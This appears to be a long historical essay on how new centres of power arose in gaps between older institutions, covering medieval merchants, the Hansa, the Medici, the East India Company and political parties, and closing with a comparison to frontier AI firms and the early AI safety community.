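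So the papacy could threaten a king's rule, but only with the help of armed men who had their own grievances. Its more lasting effect may have been administrative. The legal historian Harold Berman argued that the papacy built the first modern Western legal system, with professional courts and appeals to Rome, and that kings then developed royal law partly in rivalry with it.

Kings learned quickly from the church. Philip IV of France taxed his clergy without asking the pope. Boniface VIII replied in 1302 that every human being must be subject to the pope, and the following year Philip's men seized him at Anagni. By 1309 the popes had moved to Avignon, beside French territory.

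Martin Luther's protest in 1517 gave rulers a religious reason to take control of the church in their lands, which many already wanted to do. Sweden's king began taking over church property in 1527, and Denmark's king did the same in 1536. In 1534 the English Parliament declared Henry VIII head of the Church of England, and by 1540 he had dissolved every monastery in the country. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands. Catholic kings got much of the same control without breaking with Rome. Francis I of France, for example, had secured the right to nominate his bishops in 1516. When the pope condemned the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, the signatories had already agreed in the treaty to disregard any such protest.

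The church kept its believers and much of its organization throughout, but it lost the power to tell rulers what to do inside their own borders.

### Trading under feudal lords

*The Medieval State* (Latham, 2025) describes a Europe whose political units lacked clear boundaries, with kingdoms existing alongside self-governing cities and leagues. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt, 1994) lists the obstacles this created for merchants. France had perhaps 300 minters of coin and Germany perhaps 600. Northern France had roughly 300 codes of customary law. England may have had 25,000 local variants of its weights and measures, and lords charged traders for using theirs. A dispute with a nobleman could end in trial by combat. These conditions mattered little to people who bartered with their neighbours, but they severely hindered long-distance trade, which revived from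 the late eleventh century.

Merchants found ways round it. From the twelfth century, the counts of Champagne, east of Paris, held six fairs a year in four towns. Traders sold Flemish cloth there, Italians supplied credit, and merchants could set their debts against each other at the end of a fair instead of carrying coin home. Merchant law developed alongside the fairs, with judges who were often merchants themselves and who decided cases quickly by the custom of the trade.

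Merchants obeyed the judges at the Champagne fairs, even though a judge in Troyes could not chase a debtor to Genoa. The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed an explanation in 1990. In their model, each trader asks the judge before a deal whether the other has left a judgment unpaid. Only a trader who has asked may sue later, so everyone asks. A cheat who refuses to pay damages then finds no partners at the next fair, so the judge can enforce rulings with good records and without soldiers.

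The model is elegant, but it may be too neat. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie objected in 2012 that the counts' officials policed the fairs and enforced many of the contracts. If they are right, the merchants traded under a lord's authority. But the count controlled the site and dates of the fairs, not the routes, firms or credit that came together there, and traders who disliked his terms could go elsewhere. The merchants were therefore working in a gap between lords more than outside lordship altogether.

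Merchants' threat to stay away was stronger when they acted together. A ruler who robbed one merchant could expect the others to keep coming, and their taxes became more valuable to him once the victim had gone. So merchants needed organizations that could make everyone stay away at once and punish those who didn't.

The bill of exchange let merchants pay abroad in another currency without carrying coins that robbers could steal. A trader in Bruges received Flemish money from a banker and signed an order telling his partner in Venice to pay a stated number of ducats, some weeks later, to the banker's correspondent there. The banker set an exchange rate that would normally earn him a profit when he brought the money back. This amounted to interest, which Church law forbade, but the uncertainty of exchange rates made the deal defensible. On three such loans to one client, the Bruges branch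 of the Medici bank made a profit twice and just broke even once.

Padgett and McLean (2011), in *Economic Credit in Renaissance Florence*, list the bill alongside double-entry bookkeeping, partnership contracts and commercial courts as the inventions that economic historians usually credit for the city's early lead. They see a tension between that story of impersonal markets and what Florence was like. Padgett puts the puzzle bluntly: how did such a conservative place, with no wish to innovate, invent so much? (His general answer, with Powell, is the recombining of existing networks.)

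With these tools a small city could operate on a very large scale. Early in the fourteenth century, Florence's dependent territory was somewhat smaller than Yorkshire, yet its companies had agents in every important centre of western Europe, according to Russell's *The societies of the Bardi and the Peruzzi* (1918). The merchants had no trouble reaching beyond older boundaries, but they were vulnerable to customers who commanded armies. Edward III of England reportedly owed the Bardi 900,000 gold florins and the Peruzzi 600,000, and did not repay them. Historians have questioned the sums and whether the king alone brought the two banks down, but both had collapsed by 1346.

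### The Hanseatic League

German towns formed leagues to stop lords from preying on them. About 89 towns joined the Rhenish-Swabian League against their feudal overlords in 1385. The most powerful league, the Hanseatic League or Hansa, had no king, territory or standing army, but its 160 to 200 member towns monopolized most of northern Europe's trade. It kept stations in London, Bruges, Bergen and Novgorod. In 1358 it moved its Bruges station to Dordrecht until the Flemings gave way, and in 1370, after a war, it dictated terms to Denmark.

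It also operated with little authority over its members, which Spruyt considers its undoing. Its parliament passed decisions and left the towns to carry them out. Towns kept their own weights and measures because they profited from manipulating them. They could not agree on a currency, and traders dealt in Lübeck marks, Rhenish guilders and Flemish pounds. To keep trust within the group, the league fell back on rules more typical of a clan. Members could not marry outsiders, and a man who went into partnership with one could lose two fingers.

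In war, some towns let others do the fighting, and foreign kings learned to exploit this. A Danish king once announced that certain privileges the whole league had negotiated belonged to the Wendish towns but not to the Prussian ones. The Prussians wrongly concluded that the Wendish towns had made a private deal.

Treaties caused the same trouble in reverse. Prussian towns refused to sign the 1437 peace with England, but the Hansa still insisted that the English owed them its benefits. In the sixteenth century the English asked for a list of member towns to tell which ships were entitled to privileges. The league refused, fearing that the crown would act against the towns one by one. When the English complained of piracy, the league said it had no control over individual towns.

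The Hansa does well on gap and reach, two of the four tests. Its means were only partly its own. Ships, capital and courts belonged to the towns, but the trade depended on privileges abroad, which a strong enough ruler could cancel. Elizabeth I closed the London station in 1598. A handful of towns attended the last general assembly in 1669.

Reorganization is the odd case because when kings changed their states to fit the new commerce, they became more useful to merchants and made the merchants' own institutions less necessary. The number of French mints fell from roughly 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century. Judges stopped ordering trial by combat, and royal law gradually replaced the law that merchants had run for themselves. The English crown raised a good part of its revenue from customs duties, which Italian bankers collected for Edward I.

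### Why sovereign states won

The sovereign territorial state, with one final authority inside fixed borders, displaced the city-league and the city-state. All three had outgrown feudalism by about 1300. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt denies that this result was inevitable and gives three reasons for it.

Sovereigns could prevent free riding at home. A king who gained revenue from a prosperous realm had a motive to standardize coins, courts and measures, and some power to do so. Sovereigns could also make believable promises abroad, because a king spoke for all his subjects within a known territory. Other rulers therefore preferred to deal with states like their own. As people noticed these advantages, towns left the league for a prince's protection or declared themselves independent, and German princes copied the administration of territorial states.

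The Westphalian negotiations are his best evidence. The princes refused to recognize the Hansa, but they admitted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as individual cities. These were among the league's leading members, though each was far weaker alone than the league had been. Unlike the league, each city had a definite territory and someone who could sign on its behalf.

The usual rival explanation is that large states won the wars. Spruyt answers that size predicts the outcome badly. In the mid-fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60 percent higher than France's. Genoa could reportedly raise 40,000 men in 1295, while France's standing army numbered about 14,000 a century and a half later. Tiny German principalities survived into the nineteenth century. He accepts that other things mattered, including new trade routes, ocean shipping and the migration of the herring.

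Parts of Spruyt's argument are weaker than they look. He faults the Italian city-states for mostly standardizing weights and measures only in the eighteenth century, but France got uniform measures only after its revolution of 1789. French kings had issued repeated edicts on the subject in the sixteenth century, which suggests that people were ignoring them. Spruyt also cites the Dutch Republic as a small territorial state that beat larger ones, but it was a union of seven provinces that jealously guarded their sovereignty, so it had some of the Hansa's problems. These objections weaken his case about efficiency at home more than his case about promises and recognition.

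### The Medici and the holes in Florence's elite

Merchants already governed the city-state of Florence. The city filled its main offices every two months by drawing names from bags, to stop any one faction from holding on to power. The Medici therefore used a gap inside the ruling class, the kind of gap within power organizations that Mann later added to his account.

In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) asked who followed the Medici and why. They counted everyone with the same surname as one family, and identified 215 elite families from records of who qualified for high office, who spoke in the government's advisory meetings and who belonged to the old nobility. For 92 of these families, they could code nine kinds of tie from the historian Dale Kent's book on the Medici faction, including marriages, partnerships, trade, bank jobs, loans and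 patronage. They took data on wealth from a 1427 tax survey.

Neither wealth nor family age cleanly separated the Medici's supporters from their opponents. Contemporaries saw the Medici as leaders of the "new men", families who had only recently gained access to office, against the old rich, whom historians call the oligarchs. But median wealth was 20,874 florins for families on the Medici side and 21,053 for their opponents, against 9,052 for neutrals. The oligarchs included few new men, but the Medici side also had many old families.

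Ties predicted party membership much better than attributes did. Padgett and Ansell used only marriage and business ties to sort the 92 families into blocks, grouping those that had similar links to the same outsiders. They then compared the blocks with party lists. In the blocks that reached the rest of the elite only through the Medici, 93 percent of families had joined the Medici party. Elsewhere, 59 percent had joined the oligarchs, or 82 percent excluding neutrals.

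Oligarch families were thoroughly intermarried, while members of the Medici party were tied to the Medici but had few links to each other. The Medici married old families from other quarters of the city and did business with neighbours, many of them new men. Only 14 percent of their marriages were within their own quarter, compared with 36 percent for a group of the grandest oligarch families. For business ties, the figures were 59 percent and 31 percent. With one exception, the Medici did not marry the followers they traded with. The old families despised the new men and rarely met them, so the followers could not easily combine against the Medici.

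Padgett and Ansell argue that nobody designed the Medici network, although it looks carefully planned. In 1378 Florence's wool workers, the Ciompi, revolted and briefly took over the government, and some old families, including the Medici, cooperated with the regime that followed. When the oligarchs returned to power in 1382, they refused to marry into these families and allied themselves with wavering families by marrying across neighbourhoods. The Medici could find no willing marriage partners of their own rank nearby, so they looked in other quarters of the city, where they met other outcast families. They escaped complete exclusion, probably because Vieri di Cambio de' Medici had calmed a crowd that asked him to lead a revolt in 1393.

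The second half of the party joined because of taxes. Wars with Milan and Lucca between 1424 and 1433 cost so much that they were destroying family fortunes, and neighbours assessed each other's share of the taxes. New men first organized in religious brotherhoods. The oligarchs suppressed these, so the new men looked for powerful neighbours to protect them. Most patricians were too closely tied to the oligarchs, but the Medici were free to help, and 90 percent of the new men they had business ties with became active supporters.

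Cosimo de' Medici also lent heavily to the state during the wars, at good rates, and came to be seen as its rescuer. The oligarchs exiled him in 1433. The lottery soon produced a government that favoured him, and on September 26, 1434 his chief opponent, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, called out armed supporters to seize the city hall. Only some came, and they talked among themselves and drifted off. The Medici's followers turned out promptly, although Cosimo was in Venice. He returned in triumph without a battle.

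For the next thirty years Cosimo ran Florence while seldom holding office. When visitors begged him to act, he tended to answer with a polite "Yes my son, I shall look into that". Padgett and Ansell call this style robust action. Cosimo made moves that different people could read in different ways, which left his options open while his opponents committed themselves. Padgett and Ansell could not say what he wanted beyond keeping his options open, and they doubt that he planned to take the state until quite late.

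The 92 families over-represent people active in the factions, and many marriage dates are estimates. Kent identified the oligarchs from lists of those exiled after the Medici won, so the winners in effect chose who counted as an opponent. But the gap between 93 percent and the near-useless wealth figures is too large for these faults to explain.

Money was not the main source of the Medici's power. The Alberti had been the pope's bankers before them and ended up in exile, and the Medici bank employed so many oligarchs that it was no use for rallying a party. Wealth paid for the family's loans and favours, but its control came from being the only link between otherwise unconnected groups, a position it held because its enemies had blocked all its other options.

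At first, the change in 1434 put a new elite into old offices more than it reorganized the government. The lottery for offices continued, but the Medici made sure that suitable names went into the bags. The structure of government changed slowly, with a Council of One Hundred in 1458 and a Council of Seventy in 1480 that concentrated power among the Medici's friends. Even marriage became state business. In a sample of late fifteenth-century matches recorded by the secretary of Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo, 12 of the 14 joined families from different quarters of the city.

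### How the bank ended

The Medici bank did not share in this success. It had branches from London to Rome, but under Lorenzo, who took over in 1469, the managers abroad lent to princes much as the Bardi had. The London branch lent to Edward IV, and the Bruges branch lent to Charles the Bold, duke of Burgundy, who died in battle in 1477 with his debts unpaid. The general manager, Francesco Sassetti, failed to restrain them. *Francesco Sassetti and the Downfall of the Medici Banking House* (Florence Edler de Roover, 1943) notes that Adam Smith also blamed the managers. Smith concluded that a ruler makes a bad merchant.

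Her husband, Raymond de Roover, argued in *The Decline of the Medici Bank* (1947) that the bank's strength and weakness both become clearer once one knows whether its funds came from the partners or from outsiders. A bank that lends mostly other people's money earns more in good years and has less to fall back on in bad ones. He had no balance sheets to settle the question then, but the discovery of the bank's confidential ledgers in 1950 let him reconstruct the business in detail. According to his *The Rise and Decline of the Medici Bank, 1397-1494*, the bank collapsed when Florence expelled the family in November 1494, after Lorenzo's son Piero had surrendered the city's fortresses to an invading French king.

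The Medici came back in 1512 with Spanish troops. They became dukes in 1532 and ruled until the line died out in 1737, but they never reopened the bank.

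## Two harder cases: chartered companies and political parties

The East India Company is a hard case for interstitial emergence because a state backed it from the start, when Elizabeth I created it by charter in 1600. Political parties are a hard case because they usually start outside the state but want to run it, so it is unsurprising when they change it. Still, an account of new power should cover both. The Company came to govern most of India, and a Russian party with perhaps 24,000 members at the start of 1917 held the capital by the end of that year.

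### A monopoly on paper

The charter gave a group of London merchants the sole right to English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, points out that the monarch could cancel it with two years' notice and little justification. The Stuart kings undermined the monopoly without giving notice. James I licensed rival traders in 1604 and 1607, and in 1617 he chartered a competing company under his Scottish seal, which the English merchants had to help buy out. Charles I held £10,000 of stock in another rival. In 1641 he took the Company's whole stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan, and the Company recovered only about half.

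The East India Company learned to protect its monopoly by lending to the government. In the late 1690s the government gave the trade to a new syndicate that offered a loan of £2 million, when the old company had offered £500,000. The two merged in 1709, and the merged company lent Queen Anne £1.2 million without interest. In 1744 it lent George II another £1 million, about a tenth of a wartime deficit, and got its monopoly extended to at least 1780.

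After 1744, governments stopped reopening the Company's terms before they ran out. Bogart credits calmer party politics and better public finance. Once the Treasury could sell the public a standard perpetual bond, the Three Percent Consol, it had much less need of emergency loans from a trading company. British governments escaped their dependence on the Company by building their own capacity to borrow.

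In Asia it was a minor power. Before 1750 it rarely had more than a thousand soldiers, and it formally deferred to the Mughal emperor, whose local rulers mostly refused to let it fortify its posts.

### Plassey, Bengal and the bailout

In 1756 the nawab who ruled Bengal, the richest province of the weakening Mughal empire, captured the Company's post at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it with Company troops, a royal regiment and a naval squadron. In June 1757 he beat the nawab's much larger army at Plassey, mainly because he had arranged for one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold back. Clive then made Mir Jafar nawab. The directors in London had ordered none of this, and a letter took roughly six months to reach them.

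In 1765, after another victory, the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for a fixed tribute. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year. The Company now had income from people who, unlike customers, could not go elsewhere. It increased its tax demands while Bengal starved in 1769 and 1770, according to *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (ThePrint, 2026), a column by the management scholar Gautam Mukunda. By the lowest estimate a million people died, and perhaps ten million did.

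From 1767 the British government required the Company to pay it £400,000 a year. The Company then ran short of money, which Bogart blames mainly on the cost of war in India and partly on these payments. A banking panic in London in June 1772 made the shortage worse, because the Company relied on short-term credit and had warehouses full of tea it could not sell. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and made it easier to export its tea to North America, where colonists in Boston threw some of it into the harbour.

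By this time the government could no longer end its permission without serious losses. If the Company had gone bankrupt, ministers would have faced unpaid customs duties, angry creditors and the risk that France might take a rich province.

### Eighty-five years to take it back

| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Set up a governor-general and council for Bengal and a royal court at Calcutta | Trade, taxes, army and appointments |
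| 1784 | Put a Board of Control, made up of ministers, over Indian policy | Trade, appointments and the power to recall a governor-general |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to everyone | The monopoly of trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and the Company's trading business | Day-to-day administration, under ministers' orders |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown | A guaranteed dividend, until dissolution in 1874 |

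The steps in the table did not follow a plan. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a bill to put the Company under much tighter government control. The Company's directors and shareholders joined forces with the king, the House of Lords rejected the bill, and Fox's government fell. His successor, William Pitt, passed a bill the next year that left the Company its trade and its power to make appointments.

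Ministers also learned to influence the Company from inside. *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips 1940) describes how Henry Dundas, who led the Board of Control, used government influence among shareholders to get his preferred candidates elected as directors.

Bad luck had a good deal to do with the Company losing its Indian monopoly in 1813. Manufacturers in the north of England wanted the trade, and supporters of opening it sent Parliament 130 petitions. But an assassin had also killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, and the election that followed left the Company poorly connected to the government. By Bogart's count, 57 percent of the Company's members of Parliament (MPs) sided with the government in April 1812, and 28 percent did in June 1813.

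After 1833 the directors were nearly a front for the government. Their chairman and deputy resigned that October rather than act as the ministry's instruments. One of the successors, Henry Tucker, warned that the directors would become "a screen interposed between the Government and the British people". Even so, they were still good at obstructing reform. The 1833 act called for candidates to compete for administrative posts in India, but the directors and a friendly Board quietly let the scheme drop, and the directors kept control of the appointments until 1853. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and Parliament ended the Company's rule the next year.

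### Counting soldiers and MPs

Popular accounts usually give the Company an army of 200,000 to 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. The totals are reasonable for the period after about 1815, though a common estimate for 1805 is nearer 155,000. The two-to-one ratio fits the peacetime decades after 1815 but not 1815 itself. Linda Colley, writing in the London Review of Books, puts the Company's army at a quarter of a million by that year, when the war with Napoleon had expanded Britain's regular army to nearly the same size. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian.

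The figures for Parliament vary much more. William Dalrymple, a historian of the Company, wrote in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026 that about 40 percent of MPs were shareholders. Mukunda's column says that nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its stock or drew its pay in the 1770s. Philips listed the MPs with East India interests and counted 60 in July 1784, a peak of 103 in October 1806 and 45 by 1834. Bogart, working from the same lists, gets between 9 and 15 percent of the House. The higher figures could be right for shareholding alone, since an MP could own stock without belonging to an East India interest. But Philips's lists are the safer guide to which MPs would defend the Company.

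Common Dreams quotes Dalrymple's essay as saying that around one in 20 MPs sat on the Company's board. That cannot have been true at any one time, because a twentieth of the Commons was about 28 people and the board had 24 seats. Bogart found between four and nine directors in the Commons at any one time between 1722 and 1747.

Philips noticed that the directors' strength against the Board of Control rose and fell with the number of their MPs. The Company still had 87 MPs when it lost its monopoly on the Indian trade in 1813, so a block of that size could delay a determined government but not stop it.

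### Why rulers lent out their powers

Spruyt's explanation of why sovereign states beat city-leagues applies to Europe. Overseas, the company-state was the more successful form for about two centuries. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) uses this term for a business with shareholders that could also make war and peace, tax, coin money and judge crimes. Phillips and Sharman's book *Outsourcing Empire* credits these companies, more than any government, with driving European expansion.

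They attribute the delegation to the weakness of early modern kings, who wanted Asian trade but had little money and could barely govern their own provinces. In Mann's terms, they lacked infrastructural power. A charter cost a king nothing, because investors paid for everything, including the cannon, and took the risk in return for a monopoly. Permanent capital also let a company survive the loss of a fleet, which could ruin merchants who had pooled their money for one voyage.

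Delegating power to chartered companies worked only where rulers gave up control. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal set up similar companies but kept control of them, and investors stayed away. French shares were so unattractive that nobles who owed fines could settle them by buying some. A ruler who wanted a strong company had to give it enough freedom to become a problem, so delegation and independence are less opposed than they look.

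The arrangement broke down in the late eighteenth century for two reasons. Companies that conquered large populations found that governing and defending them cost more than trade brought in. Meanwhile, states improved their finances and acquired salaried officials, so they could run distant colonies themselves. European governments revived the chartered company in the 1880s, but most of the new ones soon failed. Colley objects that many of the earlier companies were puny too. Six in ten of the men the Royal African Company sent out, for example, died in their first year. Colley adds that the book documents this weakness better than it reconciles it with the importance it claims for the companies.

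The Dutch government chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602, during its war for independence from Spain. By 1650 the company had 150 ships and 15,000 men, and it had wiped out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control nutmeg. It took territory earlier than the English company did, and for most of the eighteenth century it spent more on administration than it earned from trade. By 1800 it was bankrupt, and its possessions became a Dutch colony without the need for an act of parliament to take them back.

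Both companies fail the first of the four tests at home, since governments planned them. In Asia, the English company did grow in a gap, which opened as Mughal authority decayed and which London was too far away to supervise. Both companies had their own means for a long time, but the English one needed a loan to get through 1773, so it only half passes that test. Both clearly reached beyond older boundaries. The Dutch company passes the reorganization test in Asia but hardly at home. The English company replaced the government of Bengal and also changed Britain's, because Parliament had to build a Board of Control and then a ministry to manage India. The phrase "civil service" began as the Company's name for its non-military staff. Delegation explains how the Company began and ended, but not what Clive did in 1757.

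### The comparison with AI firms

Comparisons between technology companies and the East India Company are now common. The podcast producer Goalhanger devoted an episode to the similarities between the Company and OpenAI. Talking Points Memo compares technology billionaires to the "nabobs", Company men who came home so rich that they bought seats in Parliament. In the best-known version, *Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo* (Dalrymple, 2026), the Italian translation of Dalrymple's essay, argues that large technology companies are now as powerful as the Company was at its height.

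The comparison partly holds. The Company bought influence in the legislature, and AI companies and their executives spend heavily on American elections. Members of the US Congress have long been free to own shares in industries they legislate on, just as MPs owned Company stock. Few members of Congress could have held shares in OpenAI or Anthropic while the firms were private, but Anthropic's planned share sale would make its stock available to them.

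The most serious similarity is that governments depend on these firms. In the forum *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Alina Utrata argues that technology companies can now get their way by controlling computer systems that a state relies on, without having to persuade any official. Amazon's cloud business claimed in 2020 to serve more than 6,000 government agencies. Her main example is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, which Ukraine's army relied on when he cut off access in 2022. But neither business is an AI laboratory. An agency that rents an AI model can often switch to a competitor's, whereas Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink.

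Dalrymple concedes that technology companies have no standing armies or territory, but argues that they are increasingly part of the armed forces. In June 2025, for example, the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. He thinks this puts the companies in one way ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts. The reverse seems more likely, because reserve officers take orders from the army, whereas Company soldiers swore their oath to the Company. Discussing the Chinese firm Huawei, Colley suggested that a modern company-state might need no warships, only the technology that controls them. That is possible, but being able to sabotage a weapon is very different from being able to occupy a province.

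AI firms' lack of tax revenue matters as much as their lack of an army. Their customers can cancel a subscription, but a peasant in Bengal could not opt out of the East India Company's taxes. Dalrymple compares the market value of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI and is worth more than $5 trillion, with Germany's annual output, but market value is a guess at all of a company's future profits, while output is what a country produces in one year. Nvidia's sales come to a few hundred billion dollars a year, while German governments collect more than $2 trillion.

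Other differences get less attention. The Company had a legal monopoly, while several AI companies compete hard. No shareholder could cast more than four votes on stock held in his own name, whereas founders control several of today's technology companies. The Company's charter also expired about every 20 years, which gave Parliament a fixed date to demand something in return for renewing it. An American company needs no such renewal, so officials have to find another occasion to act.

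Dalrymple concludes that states can master corporations if they have the nerve. The Company's history supports that, though mastering it took 85 years and a rebellion. But it may not be the right precedent. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes the technology giants as becoming instruments of American power, as the Company once was of British power, and Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, also in the *Oligarchic sovereignty* forum, describe governments conscripting technology firms into national strategy. If they are right, the technology giants are more like the Company of 1840 than the Company of 1760, and the analogy is evidence for delegation.

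### The party as a technique

Until the late nineteenth century, most parties were loose groups of legislators and wealthy local backers that became active at elections. German socialists did more than anyone to develop the mass party, which enrolled ordinary people as permanent members. Members paid small regular dues and belonged to a local branch, which sent delegates to a congress. Paid officials ran the party's office and newspaper between elections.

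In *Political Parties* (1951), the political scientist Maurice Duverger stressed how parties were funded. A party with hundreds of thousands of small contributors does not need rich donors and so has no obligations to them. This gave people without property a way to acquire organized power, with the reach of a large network and much of the commitment of a small one. Nobody owned the technique, just as nobody owned writing in Mann's account of the ancient world, and Catholics, nationalists and eventually fascists copied it.

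### The Bolsheviks

Vladimir Lenin's Bolsheviks began in 1903 as a faction of Russia's Social Democrats. Open mass membership was impossible under the tsar, and in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) Lenin had argued for a core of professional revolutionaries who would be harder for the police to catch. The police infiltrated the party anyway through Roman Malinovsky, a paid informer who led the Bolshevik deputies in Russia's parliament and sat on the party's Central Committee. In January 1917 Lenin, in exile in Zurich, told an audience that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution.

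Within weeks, strikes and a mutiny in the capital, Petrograd, brought down the tsar. Liberal politicians formed a Provisional Government. Workers and soldiers elected a council, or soviet, which told army units to obey the government's military orders only where those orders did not conflict with its own. The war minister complained within days that the soviet controlled the troops, the railways and the post and telegraph. Russians called this dual power. Soviets appeared across the country. They fit the idea of growth in a gap better than any party does, because hardly anyone had planned them.

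The Bolsheviks did not lead the soviets at first, and had 105 of 822 voting delegates at the first national congress in June. But the Provisional Government kept fighting the war and put off both land reform and elections, while the Bolsheviks promised peace, land and a government of soviets. When General Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd at the end of the summer, the Petrograd soviet armed the workers to stop him. The Bolsheviks, who had warned of such a coup, soon had majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. In early November, by the modern calendar, a Bolshevik-controlled committee of the Petrograd soviet seized the capital, and the Bolsheviks presented the result to a second national congress.

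The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote for a Constituent Assembly that November, well behind the peasant-based Socialist Revolutionaries, and closed it after a single sitting in January 1918. By 1922 no other party could operate legally. Soviets still met and voted, but they had lost their power to party committees, which chose who held office. Each important ministry, factory and regiment had a party organization beside the official chain of command.

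Nobody knows exactly how many people did this. Soviet statistics give about 24,000 members for January 1917, and party leaders claimed around 80,000 in April and 240,000 by August. For early 1918, one official series gives 115,000 members and another 390,000. Branches often guessed, people joined and drifted away, and leaders reporting to a congress had reason to round up. T. H. Rigby, who wrote the standard history of the party's membership, treated the early totals as rough. Even the highest figure is less than one in 300 of the population.

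The Bolsheviks fail the gap test before February 1917, because the police monitored them closely, and pass it afterwards only because the state had collapsed. Their means were largely borrowed, since the soldiers who decided the outcome obeyed the soviet and not the party. Their reach stopped at the edges of the old empire until 1919, when they founded an international organization of Communist parties under Moscow's direction. They reorganized far more than any other case here, but they did so deliberately. Mann contrasts growth in the gaps with a direct challenge to an institution, and the Bolsheviks mounted a direct challenge, which someone else's interstitial network made possible.

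### The German Social Democrats

Germany's Social Democrats had far more members, voters and newspapers, but the state they faced was not collapsing. Otto von Bismarck's law of 1878 banned socialist associations, meetings and newspapers but still let socialists stand for the national parliament, the Reichstag. Their vote fell from 437,000 in 1878 to 312,000 in 1881, then reached 1.4 million in 1890, when the law lapsed. In 1912 they won more than a third of the vote and became the largest party. By 1914 they had over a million members and around ninety newspapers, along with libraries, choirs and cycling clubs.

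In August 1914 their deputies voted to fund Germany's part in the First World War. Fourteen had opposed this in the party's private meeting but followed party discipline in the chamber. In November 1918, with the war lost, councils of workers and soldiers, much like the soviets, formed all over Germany. The outgoing chancellor handed his office to the Social Democrats' leader, Friedrich Ebert. The next day Ebert agreed with the army command that the generals would support the government and he would leave them in charge of the troops. In December the councils' own national congress, in which his party had a majority, voted 344 to 98 against government by councils. The Social Democrats could have tried to govern through the councils, as the Bolsheviks had through the soviets, but they chose a parliamentary election instead.

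Robert Michels, a sociologist and disillusioned former member of the party, had already offered an explanation in *Political Parties* (1911), which he called the iron law of oligarchy. A large organization cannot decide everything in meetings, so it delegates to officials. They acquire skills, contacts and control of the funds and newspapers, which ordinary members cannot match. Most members are grateful or indifferent. A former metalworker with a desk and a salary does not want to go back to the factory, so he comes to care most about keeping the organization safe, though it was meant to be only a means to the party's goals. The leaders become cautious because bold action might provoke the government into destroying the organization.

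This describes the German party well, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bolsheviks were at least as oligarchic and they overthrew a state. The difference was that the Bolsheviks had very little to lose, while the Germans had seats, buildings, pensions and a legal existence to protect. It is also unclear whether the German leaders betrayed anyone. Many members were patriotic in 1914, and the party won 38 percent of the vote in January 1919, far more than the socialists to its left. The iron law has exceptions too. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union where two internal parties regularly voted each other out of office.

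Michels's mechanism can also operate outside political parties. Any organization with a cause and paid staff, including an AI company founded on a promise to humanity, may come to protect its staff's jobs over its cause.

The Social Democrats partly pass the gap test, thanks to a loophole in Bismarck's law. They had substantial means of their own. They fail on reach because the international federation of socialist parties fell apart in August 1914, when most of its members backed their own governments. Their record on reorganization is mixed. They helped to found a republic, gave women the vote and introduced the eight-hour day, but left the officers, judges and senior officials largely in place. Their means also depended on the law. Hitler's government seized the party's funds and newspapers in May 1933 and banned the party in June.

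## Did frontier AI firms grow in a gap?

The main argument that frontier AI firms grew in a gap is that governments and universities largely ignored the people who were planning, around 2010, to build a machine as capable as a human being. Hardly any official dealt with the subject, and most professors did not take it seriously. No government watched these people as closely as the tsar's police watched the Bolsheviks, whose Central Committee included a police informer.

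### The people who took it seriously

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI from causing disasters, to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded an institute in 2000 to work on machines smarter than people. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about existential risks, which are events that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics thought this community "very fringe". Another researcher, Naomi Saphra, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. These are only two researchers' recollections, and Oxford gave Bostrom an institute in 2005, so universities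 had not entirely shut the subject out.

Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That August he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the prospect of AI that rapidly improves itself. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, lists Yudkowsky as the host and the investor Peter Thiel as the funder. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Thiel then supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who worried about AI risk, invested later. Replying to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that his fund had ended up with only about 1 percent.

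Sam Altman and Elon Musk, two of OpenAI's founders, had publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the community's pessimistic writings inspired Altman to start OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had played a critical part in that decision. In a May 2015 e-mail to Musk, which later became court evidence, Altman said that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

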